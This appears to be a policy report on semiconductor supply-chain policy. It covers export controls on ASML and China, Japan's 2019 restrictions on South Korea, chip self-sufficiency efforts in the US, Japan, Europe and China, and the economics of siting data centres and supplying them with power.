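The sponsors' second argument, that American toolmakers face unfair competition, is weaker. The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) says American companies can't sell directly to China while Dutch and Japanese companies don't face the same restrictions. But Applied Materials and Lam Research each got roughly a third of their 2025 revenue from China. American rules are stricter for certain fabs and products, so American companies are at a disadvantage, but a much smaller one than the primer implies.

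A servicing ban would probably reduce China's output gradually. If a tenth of the working machines broke down beyond local repair every six months, about 197 of the 300 would still be running after two years (300 × 0.9⁴), and the fabs could use the others for parts. The machines would probably lose precision sooner, which would hurt production of advanced chips most.

The closest precedent is YMTC, a Chinese memory maker. Lam and KLA withdrew their engineers from its plants in October 2022. YMTC cut staff and delayed an expansion, but it kept producing and later released more advanced chips. The same ban might hurt SMIC more, because YMTC depended less on lithography than a processor fab does. Makers of its type of memory increase a chip's capacity mainly by stacking more layers, which takes etching and deposition tools.

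Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, went further in April, saying that without these tools China "can't make their own chips". That is too strong, since Chinese fabs already own hundreds of them. The bill might increase that number at first, because Chinese companies would have months to order more before the deadline. Before granting an extension, officials would have to explain how they would prevent such stockpiling, which the bill recognizes as a risk.

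### The Dutch and European objections

The Netherlands mainly objects to the United States deciding what ASML can export. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government considers the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026), a Chinese state-media article, quotes the prime minister, Rob Jetten, calling the bill "extremely unwise" and the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, saying that "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed."

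Past export controls partly support the Dutch position. The Netherlands restricted exports in 2019, 2023 and 2024 without an American law forcing it to, so persuasion can work. But persuasion took months or years each time and left most DUV machines on sale to older fabs. Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, also think Washington needs to rally its partners. The sponsors could reply that American pressure persuaded the Dutch, and that a deadline would speed up the next agreement.

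**Lost revenue.** China is likely to provide about a fifth of ASML's sales in 2026, or roughly €9 billion. Estimates usually put the cost of a servicing ban much lower, at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year. IO+ reports that up to $9 billion of sales could be at risk in total.

The actual loss would probably be smaller at first. ASML can't build machines fast enough for its other customers, so some of the immersion machines that China would have bought could go to fabs in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States. Sales of older models would be harder to replace, because China has built more plants for older chips than anyone else. The loss would grow if demand elsewhere weakened.

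ASML's leaders have warned for years that bans push China to build its own machines. Peter Wennink, then the chief executive, said so in January 2023, before the Dutch controls took effect. Clayton and colleagues found that Chinese firms increased research spending after American chip controls, which supports his warning. A fab that can buy ASML's machines has little reason to try an inferior Chinese one, but it may have no choice if those sales stop. Critics of the bill also expect Chinese engineers to take apart and copy the machines they already have.

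John Moolenaar, a Republican sponsor of the bill, disputes this argument. He told a Dutch newspaper that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push the company out of the market anyway. China's government was funding domestic toolmakers long before 2022, so a ban would probably speed up Chinese substitution rather than cause it. The most important question in the debate is how much faster it would happen, and no one has a good estimate. If a ban delayed Chinese AI chips by three years but brought forward a Chinese rival to ASML by one year, for example, it would look like a success to the US government but a bad outcome to ASML.

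China could retaliate with further limits on mineral exports, as it did after earlier American controls. In April 2026, it also issued regulations against extraterritorial foreign laws. Companies now risk heavy penalties if they break Chinese contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. The United States could therefore punish ASML for servicing a machine in Shanghai, while China could punish it for failing to do so.

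American pressure may also give allies a reason to avoid American parts. After the United States tightened its controls on satellites in 1999, European manufacturers developed models without American components so they could sell them freely. ASML would find that much harder, because it would have to move or replace the development of its light sources, and the bill's presumption about chips would still cover its machines. A supplier of simpler tools might be able to do it, particularly if more of the chips inside them were made without American equipment.

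### When Japan restricted supplies to South Korea

Japan has used a chokepoint against another democracy. In July 2019, it tightened export controls on three materials that South Korean companies needed to make chips and displays: photoresists, fluorinated polyimide (a film for flexible screens) and hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches wafers. Japan supplied more than 90% of South Korea's imports of the first two and about 44% of the third. Exporters had shipped under general permits that lasted up to three years, but now they needed a licence for each contract, and approval could take 90 days.

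Japan said it had found problems with South Korea's handling of sensitive goods. Most observers attributed its export controls to an October 2018 ruling by South Korea's Supreme Court, which ordered a Japanese steelmaker to compensate Koreans it had used as forced labourers during the Second World War. Japan considered the matter settled by a 1965 treaty. In August 2019, Japan also removed South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners.

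The controls did little immediate damage to production. No major South Korean fab is known to have shut, because companies had some stocks and Japan approved its first shipment of photoresist after about five weeks. But the controls endangered exports worth far more than the restricted materials. In 2018, South Korea imported about $67 million worth of hydrogen fluoride from Japan and exported about $127 billion worth of chips.

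Hydrogen fluoride shipments fell the most, with South Korea's imports from Japan down 86% to about $9 million by 2020. South Korean companies such as Soulbrain expanded their own production, and Samsung and SK Hynix approved local suppliers they had previously had little reason to try. Japanese producers did not regain the lost sales when licences resumed.

Photoresists were harder to replace. Japan's share of South Korea's photoresist imports fell only from about 93% in 2018 to 77% in 2022. Some of the new supply came from Belgium, where the Japanese company JSR has a plant, so South Korea's dependence on Japanese companies fell by less than Japan's share of imports.

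The dispute spread beyond chips. South Korean consumers boycotted Japanese goods, and Japan's beer exports to South Korea fell to zero in October 2019. Seoul announced that it would leave an agreement to share military intelligence with Japan, then suspended the decision in November, hours before the withdrawal was due to take effect. The United States, an ally of both countries, had pressed Seoul to stay.

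Japan lifted the controls on the three materials in March 2023, after a new South Korean government proposed to compensate the victims through a Korean foundation instead of making Japanese companies pay. The controls are hard to credit for this proposal, which took nearly four years and a change of president. Japan restored South Korea's trusted status that July, two days before its own controls on chipmaking equipment took effect.

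## The cost and record of national self-sufficiency

People who want their country to make its own chips can point to several risks of relying on allies. Allies can restrict exports to each other, as Japan did in 2019 with chemicals that South Korean fabs needed, even though both countries were democracies and American allies. An enemy can invade or blockade an ally, as China might do to Taiwan. An ally can also change its rules, and the US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped Israel's imports of accelerators. In a shortage, governments tend to put their own buyers first, as Russia and China did when they restricted helium exports in 2026.

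A government has legal power over plants in its own territory. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the US government can make a factory in Arizona fill military orders before Apple's, but it has no such power over TSMC's fabs in Hsinchu. A country with working fabs also has engineers who know how to run them and could help it expand. A country that waits for a war before it starts building will be too late, because it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the capacity and reach high volume, according to C.C. Wei in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

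However, a government can only give orders at home. Washington could order the Arizona fab to keep running, but it couldn't make Japanese companies deliver the photoresist. Domestic plants can also be disrupted. In February 2021, a winter storm cut power to several fabs in Texas, including Samsung's, and made a global chip shortage worse.

### What a complete chain would cost

The best-known estimate of the cost of self-sufficiency comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (2021), by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade group. The report considers a hypothetical case in which each major region builds everything it needs to meet its own demand for chips at 2019 levels.

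| Activity | Upfront cost ($ billion) | Extra cost per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| EDA software and licensed designs | 10–30 | 3–10 |
| Chip design | 30–95 | 10–35 |
| Equipment | 90–275 | 20–60 |
| Materials | 15–40 | 5–10 |
| Fabrication, packaging and testing | 755–785 | 7–10 |
| **Total** | **900–1,225** | **45–125** |

For factories, BCG and SIA calculated how much capacity each region lacked and what it would cost to build. For software, design and equipment, they assumed that new companies would need 5 to 15 years of research before they could sell anything. The low cost estimates are based on one domestic company per activity in each region, which would give that company a monopoly there. The high estimates are based on three.

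If companies passed on all these costs, chips would become 35% to 65% more expensive. World chip sales were about $412 billion in 2019, so customers would pay an extra $144 billion to $268 billion a year. The annual costs in the table make up $45 billion to $125 billion of that. The rest would roughly pay off the upfront investment over nine years.

These figures leave out failed projects, later growth in demand and any slowdown in innovation, so the real cost could be higher. They also cover a scenario in which every region pursues self-sufficiency at once, which would add 40% to the world's factory capacity without adding any customers. For the United States alone, the upfront cost would be $350 billion to $420 billion. The chip industry had its own reasons to publish such numbers, since its members sell worldwide and were asking Congress for more modest subsidies.

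A 2024 briefing for the Semiconductor Industry Association says that global specialisation lowers chip prices by 25% to 40%. This is the 2021 estimate of a 35% to 65% price increase in reverse, not new evidence. Reversing a 35% increase takes a 26% cut, and reversing a 65% increase takes a 39% cut.

Recent investment planning suggests the cost has risen. TSMC now plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, at least 63% of the 2021 estimate for the entire American chain. That money will pay for wafer fabs, packaging plants and a research centre, but not tools, materials or memory.

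Small countries also have too little domestic demand to keep a fab busy. Nvidia's partners plan to install 200,000 GPUs in Israel by 2030. If each GPU has two large processor dies and a wafer yields 29 good ones, as in the earlier example, Israel needs about 13,800 wafers. A fab that makes 25,000 wafers a month would finish them in 17 days. To stay open, it would need foreign customers, so Israel would replace its dependence on foreign fabs with dependence on foreign buyers.

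### TSMC in Arizona

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion, including $39 billion in grants for manufacturing. It also gave companies a 25% tax credit on their investments, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025 for projects begun by the end of 2026. TSMC's planned investment in Arizona has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion, according to its page on the project. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) lists ten fabs and two packaging plants in the full plan.

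Only the first fab is making chips. It has used a 4-nanometre process since late 2024 and is producing more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The fab's second-quarter revenue was just over NT$40 billion ($1.3 billion), about 3% of TSMC's total, and its profit was a little under NT$19 billion, according to Bank of America data reported by the Chinese site ITHome. American fabs can evidently make money, though these figures overstate how profitable the Arizona fab would be on its own, because TSMC does most of its research in Taiwan and American taxpayers helped to pay for the plant.

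TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 points later. In Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), the company put the effect for 2025 at 1 to 2 points, less than it had forecast. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in 2025 that chips from Arizona cost 5% to 20% more than those from Taiwan.

For AI, that premium hardly matters. If a $20,000 wafer costs 20% more in Arizona and yields 29 good dies, each die costs an extra $138. A GPU with two such dies would cost $276 more to make, or about 1% of a $30,000 selling price.

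Arizona's lag behind Taiwan is a bigger problem. TSMC began volume production of 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan at the end of 2022 and aims to do so at its second Arizona fab in the second half of 2027. It finished that building in 2025, but *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that equipment would start arriving only in the fourth quarter of 2026. Nvidia's Rubin GPUs use a 3-nanometre process, so Arizona can make the processors for Nvidia's previous generation but not for its current one. The third fab should make 2-nanometre chips by the end of the decade.

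Some of this delay is deliberate. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab* describes a Taiwanese law that bars TSMC from taking its most advanced process abroad. TSMC can legally make 2-nanometre chips in Arizona once it starts its next process, A14, in Taiwan in 2028. According to *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*, a TSMC executive said the company aims to offer CoWoS packaging in Arizona before 2029.

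### Tariffs and the deal with Taiwan

Washington has also used tariffs to bring chipmaking to the United States. In January 2026, it put a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, exempting those going into American data centres, and threatened a broader tariff. In a trade deal the same month, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit.

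The deal lets a Taiwanese company that is building an American fab import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the chip tariffs. Once the plant is finished, the allowance falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company building a fab for 20,000 wafers a month could import the equivalent of 50,000 a month duty-free during construction and 30,000 afterwards. It would need to start another plant to get the larger allowance again.

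The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes TSMC's latest $100 billion for Arizona to the deal. TSMC attributes it mainly to demand from its American customers. Both explanations are plausible, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each factor contributed.

The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term in January 2029, according to the Stimson Center. Taiwan has called moving 40% of its capacity impossible. TSMC gets about 3% of its revenue from Arizona and roughly three-quarters from American customers, so Arizona supplies about 4% of what those customers buy from the company. Reaching 40% would take a tenfold increase in two years, and TSMC plans to start volume production at only one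 more Arizona fab before 2029. Intel and Samsung could contribute, but probably not enough. Meanwhile, TSMC is building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan.

### Intel

Intel matters to the case for self-sufficiency because it develops its own chipmaking processes in Oregon. If the United States lost contact with Taiwan, TSMC's Arizona fabs might keep using their existing processes, but most of the engineers who develop new ones are in Taiwan.

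Intel's latest process, 18A, is roughly equivalent to TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Its reported volume in July was up to 15,000 wafers a month (Shilov, 2026, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims*). *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) reports that yields had reached 70% by November.

What a 70% yield means depends on the size of the die. If the figure is for a laptop processor of about 1 cm², the simple yield formula gives 0.7⁸, or 6%, for an accelerator die of 8 cm². Spare circuits and clustered defects would raise that figure, and Intel could join several smaller dies instead. Even so, Intel would have a lot of work to do before it could make Nvidia's largest dies at a reasonable cost.

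In November 2026, Intel announced its first outside customer for the 18A family after years of seeking one, according to Rojas (2026) in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*. The customer chose 18A-P, an improved version. Intel has not disclosed the customer's name, the volume or the production date, according to 박 (2026) in *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*. Separately, Microsoft became the first company to say publicly that it would use Intel's EMIB packaging for its own chips.

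Intel still loses a lot of money on manufacturing. Hsiao (2026), in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*, found that its factories were improving faster than its business with outside customers. Intel also misjudged demand, cancelling fabs in three countries and then running out of capacity, according to James (2026), in *Intel's fab roadmap examined*. Governments that subsidise a single national company share the consequences of such mistakes.

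### Japan and Europe

Japan is supporting two very different projects. One is Rapidus, a company that Toyota, Sony and six other Japanese firms founded in 2022. It is trying to go straight to making 2-nanometre chips with technology from IBM. Rapidus made its first 2-nanometre test transistors in Hokkaido in July 2025 and aims for volume production in the fiscal year ending in March 2028. *The myth of AI sovereignty*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, presents Rapidus as a specialist in fast, customised production.

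Rapidus has good reason to avoid competing directly with TSMC, but it will learn to raise its yields more slowly if it makes small batches for many customers. It has published no production yields. If it succeeds, though, Japan will have engineers who can develop advanced processes without TSMC.

TSMC's plants in Kumamoto are a safer investment because they use processes that already work. The first plant uses older processes to make chips for cars and cameras. TSMC planned to make chips of about 6 nanometres at the second, but now intends to make 3-nanometre chips in Japan. Its customers would then have a source of advanced wafers outside Taiwan and the United States, although Kumamoto, like Taiwan, is prone to earthquakes.

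The European Union adopted its Chips Act in 2023, hoping to mobilise €43 billion and raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission forecast a share of only 11.7%. *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) cites the cancellation of Intel's €30 billion fab in Magdeburg and Wolfspeed's plant in Ensdorf as signs that money alone isn't enough. TSMC is building a fab in Dresden with three European partners, but it will make chips for cars and industry.

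All 27 member states have asked for a successor to the EU Chips Act, usually called Chips Act 2.0, with more precise aims than a share of the world market. Before the first act, CSIS had similarly suggested that Europe expand in older chips, testing and packaging. This would help European carmakers more than a leading-edge fab would, as the Nexperia dispute later showed, but it would do little for Europe's supply of accelerators.

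### China under compulsion

China is the hardest test of self-sufficiency because other countries refuse to sell it much of what it needs. It was pursuing self-sufficiency long before they refused. In 2015, the government set a target of meeting 70% of the country's chip demand by 2025. BCG estimated in 2020 that Chinese companies met 14% of that demand and might reach 25% to 40% by 2025. The World Economic Forum article puts China's spending at $150 billion. In 2024, the country still imported about $386 billion worth of chips, although its factories re-exported many of them inside phones and computers.

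**Processors.** SMIC, China's largest foundry, has stayed roughly five years behind TSMC. TSMC began volume production of 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and 5-nanometre chips in 2020. SMIC's 7-nanometre chips appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023. TechInsights found chips from SMIC's next process in another Huawei phone in late 2025, but concluded that the process was still much less dense than TSMC's 5-nanometre process. SMIC made these chips without EUV machines, which few experts had expected, but each further step will be harder.

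Yields for Huawei's main AI accelerator were close to 40% in early 2025, up from 20% a year before, according to the Financial Times. Huawei has since increased its shipments, to 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026. But not all its chips have been Chinese-made. In October 2025, TechInsights found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C. Huawei had obtained many of the dies through an intermediary, despite the American rules.

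**Memory** may be a tighter limit than processors. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that China had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the American ban. At eight stacks each, that is enough for 1.6 million accelerators, or about 17 months of shipments at Huawei's recent rate. CXMT, China's leading maker of ordinary memory, planned to begin producing HBM3 in 2026, about four years after SK Hynix. Huawei has also announced its own HBM. Memory slower than HBM4 would still be useful, but it would leave part of each processor idle.

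Chinese toolmakers have improved most in etching, deposition and cleaning. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were telling chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies. SMIC has tested a Chinese immersion DUV machine, but its production still relies on ASML's.

The same month, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, with help from former ASML engineers. It generated EUV light but hadn't produced working chips. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML delivered its first demonstration machines in 2006 and needed another 12 years to reach high-volume manufacturing. China could be faster, because it knows the method works and can study parts from existing machines. But it has to find substitutes for Zeiss's mirrors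 and thousands of other components.

The World Economic Forum article concludes that if China can't achieve full independence, smaller countries have no chance. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a democracy building at home could still buy from ASML and hire TSMC's engineers, though it wouldn't be self-sufficient if it bought its machines from ASML. China's experience suggests that a very large economy can get by with older, expensive chips after an embargo, but only with a decade of preparation and large stockpiles.

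### What each attempt has achieved

The subsidy figures below are rounded and include planned support. They leave out most tax credits, which for TSMC could eventually be worth more than its grant.

| Project | Public support | Most advanced chips so far | Volume and yield | Main foreign needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona | $6.6 billion grant, up to $5 billion in loans | 4 nm | About 3% of TSMC's revenue; high reported yields | Packaging, HBM, EUV machines |
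| Intel | $11 billion, mostly for a government stake | 18A (about 2 nm) | Up to 15,000 wafers a month; 70% | EUV machines, resist |
| Rapidus | About ¥2.9 trillion ($19 billion) | 2 nm prototypes | No volume production yet; yield unknown | EUV machines, IBM's technology |
| TSMC Kumamoto | Up to ¥1.2 trillion ($8 billion) | 12 nm | First plant in volume production; yield unknown | TSMC's processes, DUV machines |
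| TSMC Dresden | €5 billion | None yet; 12 nm planned | Under construction | TSMC's processes, Japanese materials |
| China | State-backed funds of about $95 billion | Beyond 7 nm, but well short of TSMC's 5 nm | About 40% for one accelerator in early 2025 | DUV machines, HBM |

Money explains only part of these results. TSMC Arizona received a grant much smaller than the support Rapidus will get, yet it already sells millions of chips because it brought a proven process and committed customers. China has spent the most and reached a more advanced process than Kumamoto, but it lacks the suppliers that make such chips cheap. All six projects still need foreign machines.

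### How much to make at home

Governments often talk about self-sufficiency when they want something less ambitious. Some want only enough domestic production for the armed forces and emergencies. Others mainly want a second source, which can be in another country.

The minimum needed for defence can be quite small. CSIS notes that the government may need to design or produce only a few highly specialised chips, such as those for nuclear weapons, none of them cutting-edge. BCG and SIA also included telecoms, energy, hospitals and essential data centres. They estimated that these uses accounted for 9% of American chip consumption, and that two or three advanced fabs could supply the processors. Over ten years, this would cost companies $40 billion to $45 billion and governments $15 billion to $20 billion. Meeting all American demand would take more than $400 billion in government incentives,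 at least twenty times the government cost of covering only these uses.

An AI emergency reserve could be smaller still. Suppose a country has a million accelerators and 5% fail each year. It would need 50,000 replacements a year with two dies each, which would take fewer than 300 wafers a month. That would keep existing services running but add no computing power. No advanced fab could stay in business on so few orders, so it would be more sensible to use a commercial plant that must serve the government first in an emergency.

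But the 2021 plan for a minimum reserve of capacity covers only wafers. Arizona will probably have enough advanced wafer capacity for that reserve before it has the packaging and memory capacity to match. The next subsidies would therefore do more good if spent on packaging and memory than on an eleventh fab.

As in the earlier six-step example, adding a second source at a chain's weakest step can reduce risk more than adding backups at all the other steps combined. A country pursuing full self-sufficiency would pay for backups at every step, including those where Japanese and American tools can already replace each other. It would also put every step under one government and often on one power grid.

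The evidence therefore favours second sources for the riskiest steps, plus a minimum of domestic capacity for countries large enough to keep a fab busy. The Arizona plants can serve as both. CEPA similarly sees such plants as a way to reduce risk and gain political leverage, not as a route to independence from Taiwan. A government that expected to lose all its allies for a decade might reasonably want more, but it would also need its own equivalent of ASML, which China still lacks.

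### Do subsidies only duplicate capacity?

Critics say governments are paying companies to build what the world already has, and for older chips they have a point. BCG warns that supply could outgrow demand, particularly for mature processes, and TSMC said in July 2026 that demand for many older chips was "not that strong". China is adding large amounts of this capacity, and much of Europe's money is also going into it. A new plant for older chips is easiest to justify if it replaces a risky supplier and its customers agree in advance to buy from it.

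The criticism is much weaker for advanced chips. TSMC can't meet demand, so new fabs will have customers. The policy also duplicates some capacity on purpose, as a backup. An advanced fab is most valuable when other supply fails, but it can also earn money in normal years.

It is harder to know whether companies would have built the fabs anyway. The Semiconductor Industry Association and BCG projected in 2024 that the US share of world chip capacity would rise from 10% in 2022 to 14% in 2032, and that it would have fallen to 8% without the CHIPS Act, according to Converge Digest. The association lobbied for the act, so the 8% figure is probably pessimistic. TSMC's grant was about a tenth of the $65 billion it first agreed to invest, and the company has since pledged another $200 billion without a new grant. Tax credits, the threat of tariffs and orders for AI chips may have mattered more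 than the grant. If so, governments could leave most ordinary expansion to the market and save direct grants for projects that customers won't pay for on their own, such as approving a second resist supplier or keeping spare packaging capacity.

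## Data centres, electricity and models

AI accelerators need data centres with enough electricity and cooling, and most of these data centres are in the United States. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and Israel are essential to making AI chips but run few of them. Companies outside the United States and China train hardly any of the leading models.

### Where the computing power is

In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power in large clusters, according to Epoch AI. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, put China's share at 14% and the European Union's at under 5%. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seemed to have less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic. South Korea makes most of the world's HBM but had no major AI cluster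 publicly known to be operating.

Newer estimates use customs records, which track accelerators well because companies package nearly all the advanced ones in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China made itself. In the first half of 2026, the American share was 78%, according to Epoch AI's customs data. China had about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many were less powerful.

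The Chinese figures are probably too low. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats similar data as a lower bound, because outsiders can verify only some of China's systems. The figures may also leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, and its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's compute. If the 10% figure missed all of those chips, China's real share would be about 15%, still far below the American share.

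Europe plans to catch up. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that European AI capacity will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 gigawatts in 2031, with 37% of it in France. This assumes that companies and governments build most of what they have announced. Even so, Europe's projected share of the world total is less than about 11%.

### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to find out why companies choose some countries over others, and used the results to argue that democracies should build AI infrastructure together. The model estimates the value of a 100-megawatt data centre in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States.

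The model covers twelve years of operation. It assumes the data centre uses Nvidia's GB200 chips, which rent for $10 an hour at first, work 70% of the time and last four years. It subtracts the cost of chips, construction, electricity, staff and taxes from the rental income, then discounts future years at about 6% a year after inflation. It also adds a final value of eight times the site's average annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Each country's result is the average of one case in which the owner burns gas on site until the grid connection is ready and another in which the owner waits for the grid.

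An American data centre of this kind is worth about $10 billion. The table shows how much of that value the owner would lose in various circumstances.

| Change | Loss ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | About 550 |
| Electricity prices double | 441 |
| Typical state tax breaks end | 338 |
| Opening three months late | About 178 |
| 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60% of it | 172 |
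| Hot climate instead of a cool one like Finland's | 60 |

The cost of a year's delay comes almost entirely from the discount rate. If an owner receives $10 billion of value a year later, and money is worth 6% less for each year of waiting, the loss is

$10 billion × (1 − 1/1.06) = $566 million

which is very close to the model's figure. The site would earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, but a delay mostly postpones that income and doesn't destroy it. At a discount rate of 10%, a year's delay would cost about 9% of the value instead of 5.5%. The real cost could also be higher for an AI developer, because one that released its next model late might lose customers for good.

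Electricity is a small part of a data centre's costs because the chips are so expensive. A 100-megawatt site running all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. At $70 each, that costs $61 million, or less than 3% of a year's revenue at full capacity. Cheap land and labour don't help much either, because chips and other computing equipment make up about 80% of the upfront cost and their prices are similar everywhere. Demand matters more than any of these costs. If revenue rose by 5%, the data centre would be worth about 8.5% more.

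### How fast countries build

By the report's estimates, a typical project takes 22 months to start running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. At $550 million a year, the extra 18 months in Germany compared with the United States would cost an owner more than $800 million.

The UAE ranks first overall, about 3.5% ahead of the United States, and Germany ranks last. A two-month lead is worth only about 1%, so taxes and other costs must account for most of the UAE's advantage. But the gaps between countries are small enough for delays to change the order. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, while India would rise from fifth to second if its own projects took a year less.

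These rankings are less precise than they look. The estimates for the United States draw on about twenty large projects, while the one for India's grid relies mainly on two sites owned by the same company. The estimates usually count time from when a company announces a project, which leaves out the search for land and the early permits. The model also assumes that a chip earns the same revenue in every country, although cloud prices in South Korea were 23% higher than in the other countries studied.

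More importantly, the model leaves out Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and Israel. Taiwan and the Netherlands would probably do badly. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, and in 2024 its state power company stopped approving data centres above 5 megawatts in the north of the island. Dutch companies face long waits for grid connections.

The model also assumes that owners can get chips. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that chip production has become a binding constraint in 2026. If so, a country that builds data centres faster gets a bigger share of the available accelerators, but the world doesn't get more of them. Faster permits in Germany, for example, could move compute to Europe from elsewhere.

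### Getting electricity to the site

The biggest delay for a new data centre is usually the grid connection. Utilities have to study whether the grid can carry the extra load, then often need to add lines and generation. In 2024, new American power plants above 20 megawatts took a median of 30 months to get approval to connect, and another 35 months to start commercial operation. Buyers in North America wait more than two years for large transformers, and many of the critical parts come from China.

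Many American developers avoid the wait by installing gas turbines or engines on site. In the sample behind the American estimate, sites with their own power took an average of 13 months to open their first phase, compared with 25 for sites that relied on the grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because they expected longer queues and thought the sample overrepresented fast projects.

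On-site gas power costs more than grid power in most places, pollutes the air and is hard to scale to several gigawatts. Turbines are also scarce, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest makers, is sold out through 2028. Most data centre owners therefore want to switch to the grid eventually.

Some remedies are cheap. When grid operators make developers pay to stay in the queue, about two-thirds of data-centre requests disappear, according to people in the industry. Texas lets new power plants connect before all the grid upgrades are finished and limits their output when lines are full. It connects projects in two to three years, while five to seven is typical elsewhere in the United States.

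Data centres can also use less power when the grid is busy. The International Energy Agency estimates that if they cut their demand 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, the American and European grids could supply another 110 gigawatts of data centres. Epoch AI expects all the world's AI data centres to need a little over 100 gigawatts by 2030. The new sites wouldn't always be where the spare capacity is, and owners would need batteries or work they could postpone. This approach should still be much faster than building power stations.

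Voters may be harder to win over than engineers. Data centres are unpopular in American polls, and legislators in several states, including Virginia and Georgia, have proposed blocking new ones. People who live nearby worry about higher electricity bills and pollution, while many of the benefits go to customers elsewhere. If governments ignored these residents to speed up permits, the resulting lawsuits and bans could cause more delay than the faster permits prevented. Governments could instead offer quick approval to developers that pay for new generation and grid upgrades, which would cost taxpayers little.

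### The Gulf states as hosts

The UAE builds quickly partly because its government can order state-owned utilities to prioritise AI. In May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati company G42. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that the first two buildings, with a capacity of 200 megawatts, were complete, about 19 months after the announcement. Iran attacked the UAE during that period.

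The Gulf also has money. The first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus, known as Stargate UAE, is expected to cost $30 billion. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States in return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). An Emirati fund is also backing a large data-centre project in France. Democracies can therefore use Gulf money without putting their chips in the Gulf.

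The war showed why they might prefer to. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud company. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports AWS as saying that drones "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain by landing nearby. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* lists banking, payments, ride-sharing and food delivery among the services disrupted.

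AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", which are physically separate groups of data centres. Fortune (2026) explains that other data centres can normally take over when one fails, but may run out of capacity if several fail together. This design protects customers against fires and power cuts, which usually affect one place, but an enemy can attack several zones in the same week.

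The damage to AWS data centres in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what AWS's backup systems were designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). In September, AWS said it couldn't recover data that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that the Bahrain region was effectively offline. An AI company can protect its models by keeping copies on another continent, but destroyed accelerators have to be replaced, which is hard in a shortage.

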